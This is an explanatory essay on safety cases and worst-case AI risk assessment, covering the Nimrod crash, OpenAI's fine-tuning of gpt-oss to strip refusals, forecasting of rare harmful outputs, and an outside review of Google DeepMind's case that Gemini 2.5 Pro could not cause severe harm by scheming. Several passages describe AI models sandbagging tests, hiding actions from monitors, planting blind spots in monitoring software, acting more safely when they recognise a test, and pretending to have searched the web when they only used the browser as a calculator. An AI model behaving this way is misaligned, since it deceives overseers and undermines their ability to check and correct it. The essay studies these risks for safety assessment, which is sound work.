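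The aircraft's long service probably made all three organisations comfortable with too little work. Commercial pressure and careless checking then allowed the resulting safety case to be approved. It is impossible to tell whether anchoring in the strict sense contributed, because no comparable team assessed the bay without knowing the aircraft's history. The evidence for confirmation bias is stronger, since the safety case cited service data to support a claim that the data contradicted. But people who have not looked at the data can make the same mistake without any bias in how they weigh evidence.

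### Arguing that a system is safe

Haddon-Cave thought that the usual form of a safety case encouraged this sort of error. He complained that safety cases tended to be self-fulfilling, because the people writing them argued that a system was safe instead of examining how it might be unsafe. Nancy Leveson, whose warning about omitted threats came up earlier, has made a similar argument since at least 2011, including in the working paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2016).

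Her main concern is confirmation bias, which she thinks can spread from the engineers to a regulator who reads their argument and who may then adopt their outlook instead of acting as an opponent. She proposes that safety engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, because the designers have already thought about why it should work and another argument for that adds little. For the Nimrod, the engineers would have worked back from an imagined accident, as in a pre-mortem, and asked how fuel could get to the duct, which should have led them to the refuelling valve.

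Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, find the risk of confirmation bias credible, but they reject some other criticisms as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only after development is over. They also point out that nobody has shown whether most other safety activities work, which makes it hard to say that engineers would do better without safety cases. Hobbs (2015) is more pessimistic in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, citing research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of the bias.

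Others doubt that the bias is specific to safety cases. In the online discussion *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Ladkin (2014) asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs in the United States do not suffer from it "in spades". A contributor to a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), knew of companies that presented the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems, and saw no systematic difference in how assessors approached them. This is one person's experience, but it raises a fair question about how much the format matters. A system with a flawed safety argument may still be safe, as another message in the thread points out, but someone deciding whether to use the system cannot rely on that possibility.

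Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" if used properly. He recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", writing them in-house with help from crews and maintenance staff, and making them much shorter. He also endorsed advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled" and identify where more work is needed. This is a milder change than Leveson's, since whoever writes the case still argues for a favourable conclusion. Another compromise is to keep the argument but have someone search it for defeaters, as outside reviewers did with Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its developers.

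The Nimrod case does not settle which approach is best. BAE Systems found the hazard from the duct, as Leveson wants engineers to do, but failed to follow it up. The same people, with the same budget and deadline, might have abandoned a search for dangers just as early. But they missed the refuelling valve entirely, and a search that started from the explosion would have been more likely to find it.

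Researchers could compare the approaches directly by planting known errors in a safety case, giving it to reviewers working under different instructions, and counting the errors each group finds. They often rely on much weaker evidence. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* examined methods for calculating how much confidence a safety argument deserves, and found that their proponents usually offered an example with a plausible result instead of a controlled experiment or a study of past cases. This finding doesn't show how well human reviewers do, because it concerns only methods of calculation.

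We can learn very little from the Nimrod safety case about how many of its errors an attentive reviewer would have caught. It resembles an accidental planted-error test, since it contained several false claims and passed two reviewers, but QinetiQ had not read the reports and the project team had not read them carefully.

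## Two experiments that search for an AI model's worst behaviour

Anyone who looked inside the Nimrod's dry bay could have corrected much of its safety case. The dangers inside an AI model are harder to see, but its developer can copy the model, alter the copies and attack them as often as the budget allows. Two studies from 2025 took advantage of this. Before releasing a model, OpenAI researchers trained copies of it to be as dangerous as they could make them, to find out what an attacker might achieve. A group mostly from Anthropic used as few as 100 test queries to forecast the worst response among tens of thousands.

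### Testing the model an attacker would use

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss as an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its parameters, run it on their own computers and train it further. OpenAI cannot watch these copies for misuse, add filters to them or withdraw them, as a company can when it offers a model only through its own website. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people were downloading gpt-oss more than 3 million times a month.

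Developers of earlier open-weight models estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that such tests cover only the released version. The results show how the model responds to the expected user, who doesn't modify it, but a determined attacker can train the refusals away. An assessor who assumed a somewhat lower refusal rate for the worst case would still be assuming that the model would refuse some unsafe requests.

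The results of one biology test show how much this inherited assumption matters. The released gpt-oss scored about 0% on long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, because it refused to answer them. A version given further training scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

### How capable OpenAI could make gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good equipment for training models and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, and who could collect specialist data. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one much further. The researchers then took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's most effective internal training methods. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. They also trained one version to be as capable as possible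 in biology, with access to a web browser, and another in cybersecurity.

The main comparison was OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model at that level can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers also tested the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

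| Biology test | Trained gpt-oss against o3 | Trained gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long questions about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting experiments that experts had carried out | Worse | Clearly better |

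The trained model still fell short of the experts' baseline of 54% at finding errors in protocols. In four further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

Training made much less difference in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, but by no more than chance could explain, and o3 still scored higher. The researchers also tested whether the models could break into five small simulated networks. Without hints, every model scored 0%, so those runs could not show whether training had helped.

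There was also less hidden ability for an attacker to unlock, because the released gpt-oss had never refused any of the cybersecurity tasks. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time poorly and giving up on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated, however, that gpt-oss could solve 75% of the professional set if given 367 tries per puzzle. They thought that many tries could be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

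### The decision to release

Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. On average, the trained versions were less capable than o3, which was below High. Other open-weight models were already at or near the level of the released gpt-oss on most biology tests, so the researchers concluded that the release might slightly increase biological risk without significantly advancing what was possible.

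The first part of this argument relies on OpenAI's earlier judgement of o3. By the time it made the argument, OpenAI was treating its newer ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, so o3 may not have been far below the threshold. The second part compares models as their developers released them, which shows little about what an attacker could make each model do. The researchers also compared the specially trained gpt-oss with other open-weight models that they hadn't trained in the same way. That comparison probably made gpt-oss look riskier than it should have, since an attacker could train the other models too.

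OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests, and OpenAI also consulted outside experts. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the outside experts made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the experts had marked as highly urgent. One of these reviewers was METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR (2025) describes the scope of its review as intentionally narrow, because OpenAI would consider only changes that it could make within 14 business days using data it could obtain. OpenAI would therefore not have considered a recommendation to extend the search by six months.

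### What the search inherited

Wallace and colleagues dropped the assumption that the model keeps its safety training, but they kept other assumptions. They acknowledge that their training data was limited and had gaps, and that they gave the model only simple tools. They also did not try to restore the biological knowledge that OpenAI had partly filtered out of the original training data. A similar OpenAI model trained on about twice as much biology data did no better on biology tests, which gave them indirect evidence that restoring this knowledge would not bring quick gains.

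OpenAI limited the search to the three risk categories it tracks: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The researchers did no special training for self-improvement, because gpt-oss was far from the High threshold and they thought a little more training was unlikely to change that. This is a reasonable use of limited resources, but the results don't measure harms outside the chosen categories.

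Another gap is that Wallace and colleagues give no time limit for their attacker, though they describe the attacker's skill, infrastructure, data and money. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that developers should specify the attacker before they begin testing, much as medical researchers register the plan for a trial. Zhang lists six attributes: technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Since nobody can recall an open-weight model, an attacker can keep a copy of gpt-oss for years and apply methods that did not exist in August 2025.

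In November 2026, the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, published guidance on such releases. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that standard tests give only a lower bound on a model's worst-case behaviour. A harmful test result shows that the worst case is at least that bad, but a modified model could do much worse. They want developers to assess what a well-resourced actor could extract from the model, and they consider testing under malicious training necessary before release.

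Tse and colleagues also say that such simulated attacks provide "tighter upper bounds". That is too strong. Testers find out only what they themselves could achieve, so trying harder can only raise the lower bound. The result would be an upper bound only if no real attacker could do better, which needs a separate argument.

The guidance distinguishes four kinds of user, from ordinary people to actors with resources comparable to a developer's. How these users interact may matter more than how capable any one of them is. A professional team can remove the safeguards once and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download, so the expected user and the worst-case attacker may end up running the same unsafe model.

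Removing refusals also costs far less than the budget Wallace and colleagues assumed. Casper and colleagues report that the best defences designed to survive further training last only several hundred training steps when independent teams attack them. Even an attack thousands of steps long may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. A seven-figure budget therefore matters mainly for improving the model's abilities.

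Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported this kind of test before release. They add that most research on altered models concerns further training. Attackers can also merge models, remove parts of them or edit their parameters directly, and researchers have rarely tested defences against these methods.

Some newer open-weight models may have few refusals for an attacker to remove. *CyberDualEval* (2026) reports tests of ten models on cybersecurity tasks. Five of the seven closed models refused every request to demonstrate or exploit a software flaw. Of the three open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused five times, MiMo V2.6 Pro ten times and GLM 5.3 never. Testing these models as released therefore already shows much of the cybersecurity ability an attacker would get, though further training could still improve that ability.

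There is little sign that anchoring limited OpenAI's search. The researchers started from a capable attacker rather than a slightly worse version of the expected user, and they list most of the search's gaps themselves. Time, cost and OpenAI's interest in releasing the model are more obvious explanations for the gaps.

Comparing new models with existing ones could still introduce a kind of anchoring. If each new open-weight model is 5% more capable than the best one before it, every release looks like a small step, but ten releases raise capability by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering the absolute level of risk as well as the increase.

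### What a clean test result allows

OpenAI's experiment tested how much one attacker could get from a model. A model can also become more dangerous because more people use it, even if its attackers don't change.

Suppose testers put 10,000 representative queries to a model and see no failures. If each query has a probability p of causing a failure, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^10,000, which is 5% when p is about 0.0003. The testers can therefore rule out only failure rates above about 0.0003, at 95% confidence. A model with that failure rate would fail about 300,000 times in a billion queries.

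In general, after n tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is also why the Nimrod's flying record proved so little. To show with the same confidence that a model fails at most once in a billion queries, testers would need about 3 billion queries without a failure.

### Forecasting the worst query

The simple bound uses only whether each test failed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each query by measuring how close it came to causing a failure. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query may produce a refusal one time and harmful instructions another. The query's elicitation probability is the probability that a single response to it shows the unwanted behaviour.

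Testers can estimate this probability by asking the same question many times, but that is slow when the behaviour is rare. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead chose a specific harmful answer and calculated its probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word. This is much faster, but it misses other wordings of the same answer.

Most of the danger usually comes from a few queries with unusually high elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of queries will probably include worse ones. To forecast how much worse, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

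ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher score means a higher probability. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, implies that for many kinds of data the logarithm of this share falls roughly in a straight line at the top end:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one query in n exceeds is the one where S = 1/n, which gives

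Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

Converting this score back into a probability gives the forecast for the worst of n queries:

p = exp(−exp(−Q(n)))

If the worst query's probability is written as 1 in 10^z, the formula implies that z shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In the invented example below, the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 1 in 10⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has 1 in 10⁶, so z shrinks by a quarter with each tenfold increase.

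| Number of queries | z | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (tested) | 6 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million | 2.5 | 1 in 340 |
| 1 billion | 1.1 | 1 in 12 |

Testers who sampled one response to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no failures. Yet the forecast is that a billion queries will include one that causes a failure in about one of every 12 responses.

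### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they had a language model write 100,000 queries designed to get harmful information. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results from larger sets, mostly of 10,000 to 90,000. The models they tested included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku.

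They also tried the simpler method of fitting a bell curve to all the scores and estimating the extremes from it. They measured the average errors on a logarithmic scale, and the table converts these errors into factors.

| What they forecast | Error with the extreme-value method | Error with the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | Factor of about 50 | Factor of about 235 |
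| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | Factor of about 6 | Factor of about 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response | Factor of about 20 | Factor of about 330 |

The bell curve estimates the worst case from the average query and the usual spread around it, which makes it a statistical version of an anchored downside. Its forecast for the worst query was too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

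A factor of 50 is still a large error. About 72% of the extreme-value forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten, so some of the others must have missed by a very wide margin. In many of these misses, though, both the forecast and the actual probability were tiny, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. The forecasts improved with more test data, and 86% were within a factor of ten when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000.

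The method also worked in a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the researchers looked for any useful instructions instead of one exact answer. They sampled at least 100 responses to each query. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed on more than half of its attempts.

In another experiment, the researchers varied the instructions that set a model up for a particular job and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned answer was off by 0.05 on average, but by 0.14 in the cases that matter most to a developer, where no instructions in the test had made the model favour the misaligned answer.

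None of the larger sets had more than 1,000 times as many queries as the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, because that needs only a slightly longer line on a logarithmic graph. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, and there is no data at that scale to check whether the line stays straight.

### Queries from the wrong population

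The forecast assumes that the test queries come from the same population as the real ones. This was true in the experiments on dangerous substances because a language model had written all the queries for a given substance from the same instructions, but real users are more varied.

Suppose one real query in 100,000 belongs to a type that always causes a failure. A test of 10,000 queries has about a 90% chance of containing none of them, and the scores on the other queries may not show that the type exists. A billion queries would produce about 10,000 failures.

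Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a similar weakness using prompts that people had written to a chatbot and that had been marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. For all 11 models, the forecast of this probability for the worst prompt was too low. They show that this can happen when the test lacks a rare kind of prompt, or when the scores do not follow a straight line at the top end.

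Schwarzer and Niekum trained the models to be easier to forecast, rather than improving the forecast itself. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model must keep a password secret, and by a factor of about 14 in a simulated maze with traps. The worst behaviour also became less severe. However, the language models had at most 8 billion parameters. They also point out that a model trained to lower its risk score may not become safer, since it could learn to reveal the password later in its reply, where doing so would not affect the score.

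The most direct way to get representative queries is to use real ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They took conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. Most of the predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the rates in actual use after release.

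The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues found that most of the error came from differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT system, rather than from the conversations themselves.

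They also compared their forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the assumption that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as in the previous model. Their method was no more accurate overall, but it was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The last known value is often a good forecast, but it fails when the rate changes, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

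Using real conversations does not solve the problem of very rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million.

Attackers who adapt are even harder to forecast. Jones and colleagues assumed that attackers do not change their queries in response to the model. In the invented example, the worst of 100,000 queries succeeds once in 2,400 attempts, and the forecast counts it as a single query. If whoever wrote the query posts it on a forum and people send it a million times, it will succeed about 420 times. The misuse filter described earlier had the same weakness.

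### More effort and more use

The two experiments make different parts of the expected case worse. Wallace and colleagues increased the attacker's effort by letting one capable team change the model. Jones and colleagues increased the number of queries while keeping the model and the kind of user the same. A safety case may need both, and how much each matters depends on how people access the model. For an open-weight model, a forecast based on the released version is of limited use, because an attacker can remove the refusals that made harmful answers rare. For a closed model with billions of queries, rare failures matter even if nobody can alter it.

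Jones and colleagues write that a search for the most harmful query or the most dangerous training may find something too rare to happen in practice, or may miss a danger by looking in the wrong place. They add that a forecast avoids the first problem because it estimates how likely a failure is, but it depends on the test queries being representative.

Research has begun to combine the two approaches. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular query by sampling from an altered, less safe copy of the model. The copy gives harmful answers more often, so the researchers need fewer samples to find them. They then correct for how much less likely the original model is to give each answer. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples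 from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answers. The researchers use the altered copy only to measure the original model's behaviour, whereas Wallace and colleagues altered a model to see what an attacker could do with it.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) describes a method that searches for harmful prompts in stages and tracks how rare they are. It starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the worst behaviour, and generates similar prompts that produce behaviour at least as bad. If each stage keeps the worst 10%, four stages reach behaviour with a probability of 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. With as few as 200 tests, the method found cases in which models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced extremely long responses.

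Such responses waste computing power but are far less serious than help with a weapon. The probabilities also depend on how the researchers generate the random prompts. They build them from another model's internal representation of words instead of from real conversations, and the estimates changed substantially when they changed that model. Eshra and colleagues therefore recommend using the results to compare models under the same conditions, and warn against treating them as a measure of how often the behaviour would occur in real use.

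## Google DeepMind's scheming safety case and its outside review

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, even if it had aims its developers never intended. They treated the model itself as the possible attacker, whereas OpenAI's researchers attacked their own model to find out how people could misuse it.

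Six outside reviewers then spent three months looking for flaws in the argument, much as METR has done with Anthropic's risk reports. They describe the review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). The safety case assumed a hostile model, which is far from the expected case, but the reviewers found that DeepMind had kept an important expected-case assumption about how well people would supervise that model.

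### The argument and the tests

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) restates the argument. The company expects a scheming model to cause severe harm mainly by sabotaging code, research or people's decisions. To succeed, the model would need "top human-level stealth", the ability to hide its actions about as well as the most skilled people can. It would also need basic situational awareness, the ability to know facts about itself and its surroundings and use them to pursue its aims.

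DeepMind based the stealth requirement on a comparison with employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so an AI under similar oversight would have to be as good at hiding as those people.

If severe harm requires both abilities, DeepMind had to show only that the model lacked one of them. Testing for both may be a weaker backup than it looks, because a model that deliberately does badly in tests, which researchers call sandbagging, could fool both sets of tests at once, just as one tsunami disabled nearly all the backup generators at Fukushima Daiichi.

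DeepMind used five stealth tests and 11 awareness tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of each, according to DeepMind's technical report on the model, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). The reviewers judged how much each stealth test supported the claim that the model lacks top human-level stealth.

| Stealth test | What the model has to do | Reviewers' judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Cover your tracks | Do something subversive, then remove the traces | Useful support |
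| Classifier evasion | Word forbidden content so that a monitor misses it | Useful support |
| Strategic rule-breaking | Break rules covertly over a long task | Little support, because poor planning could also explain failure |
| Oversight pattern | Evade oversight | Weak evidence against the claim |
| Decision sabotage | Influence a person's decision without being noticed | Weak evidence against the claim |

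In the last test, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection.

Nine of the 11 awareness tests check whether the model notices that it must change a configuration file to finish a task, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. They concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably do these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use.

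### Assurance 2.0 and defeaters

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, developed with the computer scientist John Rushby. Whoever writes the safety case builds an argument from claims and evidence and justifies each step. Other people then look for reasons to doubt the argument, called defeaters. The writer must either answer each defeater, changing the system or the argument if necessary, or record it as a remaining doubt and explain why the risk is acceptable. The aim is to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion.

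Some defeaters contradict a claim, as a counterexample does. Others, such as sandbagging, weaken the link between the claim and its evidence. If Gemini might be sandbagging, its failure on a test is weaker evidence that it is safe, though this doesn't show that it is dangerous. Reviewers can also combine defeaters into a counter-case, an argument that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. A counter-case doesn't have to show that harm will occur.

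Small doubts about the parts of a safety case add up. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a fragment of a safety case on cyberattacks with seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). With 50 independent components at that same confidence, overall confidence would fall to 70%. They recommend that outsiders join the search for defeaters (reasons the argument might fail), because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

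### What the claim left undefined

DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the safety case. In another paper from 2025, it described severe harms as incidents serious enough to "significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers could not assess a claim without a threshold, so they set their own at more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

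DeepMind also left the deployment setting unclear. It wrote that the safety case covered "internal deployment", but this could mean use within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Search. The reviewers could not tell which teams would use the model, for what tasks or under whose supervision.

DeepMind also did not specify what counted as the system. The reviewers modeled a realistic deployment with 11 components, including memory, software tools, access controls and human supervisors. DeepMind's tests mainly covered one of them, the language model. An AI with memory could learn about its surroundings over many sessions, but most of the tests lasted a single session.

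Finally, the main claim in DeepMind's diagram was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". This claim covered any harm from a misaligned model, but the argument in the text concerned only scheming. The text was also more cautious, calling the model "almost certainly" incapable.

### Severe harm without much stealth

The reviewers next looked for cases in which ordinary oversight had failed to prevent severe harm. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, someone with privileged access made a harmful change without needing to hide it, and the usual controls did not stop it.

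The CrowdStrike outage is a better counterexample than Knight Capital's loss, which was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. The reviewers put the outage's losses in the UK alone at $2 billion or more, but the headline of the article they cite gives a maximum, "up to £2.3bn". Neither incident clearly meets DeepMind's standard of significant harm to humanity, which DeepMind does not define, and this also makes the counterexamples harder to judge.

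Both incidents were also accidents. They contradict DeepMind's supporting claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but they are weaker evidence about deliberate sabotage, because a saboteur, unlike an honest engineer, has to find a damaging change and make it look innocent. Still, if a harmful change can pass as a routine update, the saboteur may not need exceptional skill. The reviewers also mention a case closer to what DeepMind had in mind, in which the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion in 2008 after a trader concealed unauthorised positions.

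### The assumption about oversight

The threat DeepMind describes keeps the inherited assumption that oversight works as well on an AI as on an employee. DeepMind's diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" as evidence that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing the AI with employees.

An AI works faster than a person and can produce more code than anyone has time to check. Suppose reviewers block 99% of harmful changes but assume each one was an honest mistake. An employee who makes five attempts has about a 5% chance of getting at least one through. An AI that makes 500 attempts has a 99% chance, even though it is no better at hiding each one.

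The reviewers found further problems by working out their own risk pathways. In one, an engineer gives a coding assistant broad permissions on systems close to those that serve customers. The assistant changes some settings, the automated checks pass, and a colleague approves the change. An ordinary variation in traffic then causes a chain of failures at Google Cloud, which disrupts payment companies, airlines and hospitals. This pathway requires the assistant to have coding ability, but not stealth or situational awareness.

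This pathway defeats the broad claim in the diagram but not the narrower argument about scheming, because the assistant has no hidden aim. Another pathway challenges that argument more directly. A misaligned model helps maintain the software that monitors AI systems and leaves a small blind spot in it, which a more capable model exploits months later. The reviewers thought the first model would probably need situational awareness, but not the stealth of the best humans, because people could not carefully check everything it wrote.

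They rated the coding accident as moderately plausible without extra defences, and the sabotaged monitor as having low to moderate but rising plausibility. Both ratings are expert judgements made after group brainstorming, without data on how often such events happen. But weaker oversight is not a far-fetched addition to a scenario that already includes a scheming AI. DeepMind itself noted that economic pressure might lead a company to supervise AI less strictly than it supervises people.

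The human employee was a natural starting point for modeling a scheming AI, and DeepMind may have stayed too close to it. But DeepMind had already listed several ways the comparison could fail, so it had not overlooked the problem. It may have kept the assumption because doing so made a first safety case manageable. The published documents don't show whether anchoring played any part.

### Judging the risk before reading the developer's assessment

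The most useful suggestion in Barrett and colleagues' review for avoiding an anchored worst-case estimate is that reviewers estimate the residual risk, and decide which parts of the safety case are weakest, before they read the developer's views on either. Otherwise, the developer's views could become the starting point for their own.

Suppose a developer puts the chance of a severe incident at one in a million. A reviewer who sees that number before making their own estimate might double or triple it and feel they had been cautious. If they had already written down one in a thousand, they would have to find out which claim accounts for the difference.

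The reviewers did not test this advice. DeepMind had not published an estimate of the residual risk or a ranking of the safety case's weakest parts, so the reviewers had nothing to set aside and compare with later. They did try several related methods.

| Advice | What the reviewers did |
|---|---|
| Read the safety case alone before discussing it | Each reviewer recorded initial doubts independently |
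| Work out your own risk pathways | Brainstormed as a group, then developed four pathways in detail |
| Search every step for defeaters | Two reviewers took one branch each, then criticised each other's work |
| Build counter-cases | Developed three, on the tests, human oversight and the lack of evidence about the organisation |
| Judge residual risk before reading the developer's estimate | Proposed only |
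| Identify the weakest parts before reading the developer's view | Proposed only |

The reviewers had read DeepMind's argument before they began, so their own risk pathways were not fully independent. No second team used another method, so the review shows that these steps can produce findings but not that they work better than the alternatives. Many of the main concerns appeared in the reviewers' initial notes. They write that closer contact with DeepMind would have let them reject the safety case early and ask for the missing information before doing more work.

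Two people tried confirmation theory, a way of weighing evidence by how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They found that it made them examine the evidence carefully, but that the outputs were "not directly useful". They did not publish numerical scores because the probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped.

An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose a model without a dangerous ability fails a test 95% of the time, and a model with the ability fails 20% of the time. A failure is then 4.75 times as likely if the ability is missing, so someone who started out 50% confident that it was missing would be 83% confident after seeing a failure. But if the capable model sandbags, deliberately failing half of its tests and trying its best in the rest, it fails 60% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2). The ratio then falls to about 1.6, and the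 confidence to 61%. The result depends mostly on how often the model sandbags, which nobody knows.

### What DeepMind disclosed and how it used the tests

The reviewers could do this work only because DeepMind had published its argument and released its tests. They praised the argument's clear structure and found it more open about its weaknesses than most public justifications for releasing frontier models. DeepMind had already noted ten of their 20 defeaters, including sandbagging and the small, unreliable samples of human performance. It had also limited the argument to internal use of the model and its immediate successors within four months.

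However, DeepMind did not explain why the risk from its unresolved defeaters was acceptable. The four-month limit was also informal, and during those months the company would be improving skills, such as planning, that make a model better at scheming.

The reviewers held the safety case to the standard for a release decision, which may have been too strict for a research paper. They could not establish whether DeepMind had used the safety case for such a decision. In September 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* described its misalignment capability thresholds as exploratory and did not tie them to any criteria for accepting risk. But in *Gemini 2.5*, DeepMind had listed the stealth and awareness results alongside its other safety tests and concluded that the model was unlikely to pose a significant risk of severe harm. Readers could reasonably take that conclusion as a judgement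 about the released product.

On 17 April 2026, ten days before the date on the review, DeepMind gave stealth and situational awareness a more formal role in a new version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets a "tracked capability level" for them. If a model reaches that level, DeepMind will assess its residual risk. If a model reaches none of the framework's levels, DeepMind will treat its risk as acceptable, so a test that misses a real ability could let a dangerous model through.

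Google DeepMind reported in November 2025 that a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, had taken the same kinds of test and solved three of 11 awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. The stealth score is not directly comparable with Gemini 2.5 Pro's two out of five because the number of challenges changed.

The reviewers also noted, but did not pursue, that DeepMind had considered only whether the model could scheme and not whether it tended to. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in around 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when a red-teaming version of the tool ran the test. Scheming-related reasoning was notably more common in Gemini 3 models than in Gemini 2.5. The models sometimes recognised they were being tested and usually behaved more safely when they did, so these rates may be too low.

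### Trying to reuse the safety case

Most companies that use a frontier model did not build it and would like to rely on its developer's safety case. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tested whether they can, using an invented company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work beside people and wants a Gemini 2.5 coding agent to write the robots' software. Two of the six authors had worked on the earlier review, so the paper is not an independent check of that review's conclusions.

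DeepMind's safety case was of little use to RobotCorp. It assumed the oversight available inside Google, which customers do not get with the model. RobotCorp also wanted to avoid any death or any loss above $10 million, a far lower threshold than the $1 billion in the review. The team concluded that DeepMind had really written a control case, which relies on safeguards around a model, rather than an inability case.

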